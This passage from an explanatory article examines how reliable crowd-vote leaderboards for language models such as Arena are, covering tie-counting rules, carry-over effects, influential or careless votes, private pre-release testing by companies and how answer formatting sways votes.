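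Some sites choose pairs by a pattern to save votes. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), which collects votes inside real apps, compares models with similar scores more often. In a simulation with Arena's data, this method reached a typical error of about 3 Elo points using 66% of the comparisons, while taking the battles in Arena's original order required 75%. The method would probably keep all three pairs in a narrow circle like X, Y, Z, because their scores are close. It mostly drops pairs whose scores are far apart, so the gaps between those models are estimated from chains of closer comparisons, which are accurate only if the Bradley–Terry formula holds.

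A circle this narrow would also be very hard to detect. Its smallest margin is Z's 51.2% against X. With about 7,000 decisive votes on that pair, the expected result would be two standard errors from an even split, and a site that required a gap that large would still miss it about half the time. If Arena's 9.2 million text votes were spread evenly over the 90,951 possible pairs of its 427 models, each pair would have about 102 votes.

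### Which other models are on the list

If the Bradley–Terry formula described the votes exactly, removing one model from the data would change the order of the others only by chance. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed the most influential model from a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Without its battles, which made up 6.2% of the data, 28 other models changed rank, by up to ten places.

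Some of this movement must be noise, since the removal also discards thousands of votes. Fleisig and colleagues checked for this by removing the same number of battles at random. They found that including or excluding a family of models, such as Claude, moved other models by one to four places. Random removal explained some, but not all, of these shifts.

The rest of the movement is a sign that single scores don't fit perfectly, though differing tastes or near-copies could explain it as well as narrow circles. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry ranking behaves like the Borda count, an election method that ranks each candidate by how many others voters place below it. A model that does unusually well against one family therefore rises when more models from that family join the list.

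### Rising standards and the rule for ties

Rising standards can also shrink the gaps between models if a site counts "both are bad" votes as ties. In a hypothetical pair, the stronger model wins 65% of decisive votes, and ordinary ties make up 18.7% of all votes. The share of "both are bad" votes then rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, as it did from 2023 to 2024 on the 14 pairs that Chen and colleagues could follow. The example keeps the share of ordinary ties constant because they found that it stayed flat while "both are bad" votes mainly replaced decisive ones.

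| Counting rule | Lead when 15.5% are "both are bad" | Lead when 23.3% are |
|---|---|---|
| Ties and "both are bad" each count as half a win | 69.5 | 61.1 |
| Ties count as half a win; "both are bad" dropped | 82.7 | 80.2 |
| Decisive votes only | 107.5 | 107.5 |

Under the first rule, the stronger model's lead falls from about 70 to 61 Elo points. The lead doesn't change if the site uses only decisive votes. Chen and colleagues used the first rule for their own ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset built from Arena votes, instead scores a tie as 0.5 and a "both are bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss.

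The ranking can change when models collect their votes at different times, but not if every gap shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose two equally good models each face the same weaker opponent, one before standards rise and the other afterwards. Under the first rule, the earlier model would be 8.4 points ahead. That is more than the gap between fifth and tenth place on Arena's current leaderboard.

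This example probably overstates the problem for new models, because better answers offset higher standards. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all Arena votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though people had become much harsher towards unchanged models. Old models that stay on the site and keep collecting votes are therefore most at risk of having their gaps compressed.

Chen and colleagues also calculated ratings from decisive votes alone and found a correlation of 0.999 with their main ratings. This suggests that the counting rule hardly affects the overall order, though models with close scores can still change places. If the scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a correlation of 0.999 still allows typical discrepancies of 4 or 5 points after rescaling, which could easily reorder the models in fifth to tenth place.

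### What comes before a model's battles

Carry-over has to favour particular models to bias their scores. Let c be the amount that an earlier battle or conversation adds to one answer's log-odds of winning. For small effects,

change in a model's score ≈ c × (share of its battles in which carry-over helps it − share in which carry-over hurts it)

If the site draws the next two models and their sides at random, the two shares are equal and carry-over only shrinks the gaps between models.

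Arena voters judging a model launched in 2024 had just seen better answers than voters saw in 2023, which could have made them harsher. But any extra harshness would apply to both models in a battle, and Chen and colleagues found almost none.

In Arena's converted chats, by contrast, the visitor has usually chosen the model that wrote the earlier turns. According to Arena's help page, these battles appear occasionally while someone is chatting with one model. Companies with popular models will therefore benefit more often from the same-company advantage, because their models will have written the earlier turns more often.

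Suppose this advantage is worth 20 Elo points, and one company's models wrote the earlier turns in 30% of converted chats and another's in 5%. Without a correction, the first company's models would gain 20 × (0.30 − 0.05), or 5 points, on the second company's. If a fifth of all votes came from converted chats, the gain in the overall ranking would be about one point, which could be enough to decide first place in the software category.

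Arena's changelog doesn't give the size of its correction for this advantage. The correction also assumes the advantage is the same size for every company, so part of the bias would remain if some companies' models benefit more than others.

### Careless votes and missing votes

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) tested more directly how far poor votes can move a ranking. It found that models could move by up to five places if 10% of votes came from people who didn't care about the answers or who wanted to promote a particular model.

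Unlike biased votes, votes cast at random favour no model, so any changes in order come mostly from chance. They do shrink the gaps between close models by about a tenth. A slot effect acts in much the same way when each model appears equally often on each side. If voters who always choose the same side caused the whole lean in *SocialArena*, they would be about 5% of voters, half the share that Zhao and colleagues tested.

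Far fewer votes can change first place if they are chosen for their influence on the scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 57,477 Arena votes affected the scores, removed the most influential ones and refitted the ranking. Removing two votes changed the top model, and removing three changed the top five.

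In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, originally in second place, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A loss to a much weaker model lowers a score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal, because the fit considered that loss very unlikely. But removing one such loss from a model with 5,000 decisive votes would typically raise its score by only about an eighth of a point, so the top two models must have been practically tied.

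By contrast, researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change first place in MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the carefully designed questions made the ranking more stable. But MT-bench also had only six models, so the gaps between their scores may have been wider.

Taking uncertainty into account makes a ranking harder to overturn. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that moving one model above its neighbour with no overlap between their confidence intervals took, on average, 13 times as many changes as merely reversing the order of their scores. In the Arena data, random changes to 30 votes (only 0.05% of the total) barely affected the order. Order and memory effects can influence many more votes than that, but there is no reason to expect them to fall mainly on the most influential ones.

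### Private tests and presentation

Biases tied to a particular model can move its score much more easily. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that companies gained an unfair advantage by testing several private versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the best score. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Arena replied that the advantage was about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappeared as new votes came in. It rejected a figure of 100 points or more, which it said came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores.

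A rough calculation supports the smaller figure if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, about a third of them counted as half-wins, their scores would typically be about 5 points too high or too low by chance. The luckiest of 50 versions would be about 11 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, the company can gain more by choosing the best one, but fresh votes won't remove that extra gain because it reflects a better model. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they have enough votes cast after their release.

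An 11-point gain would lift Arena's tenth-placed model to third or fourth place. But a slot effect as large as the one in *SocialArena* would hardly change the model's score if it appeared equally often on each side.

Presentation can have an even larger effect because random placement can't cancel it out. A model that writes long, heavily formatted answers does so on both sides of the screen. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied more than 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French comparison site. When they adjusted for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

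Such large moves do not show that the original ranking was wrong. People may have good reasons to prefer a clearly organised answer, and Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence from other benchmarks that the adjusted ranking measured ability better.
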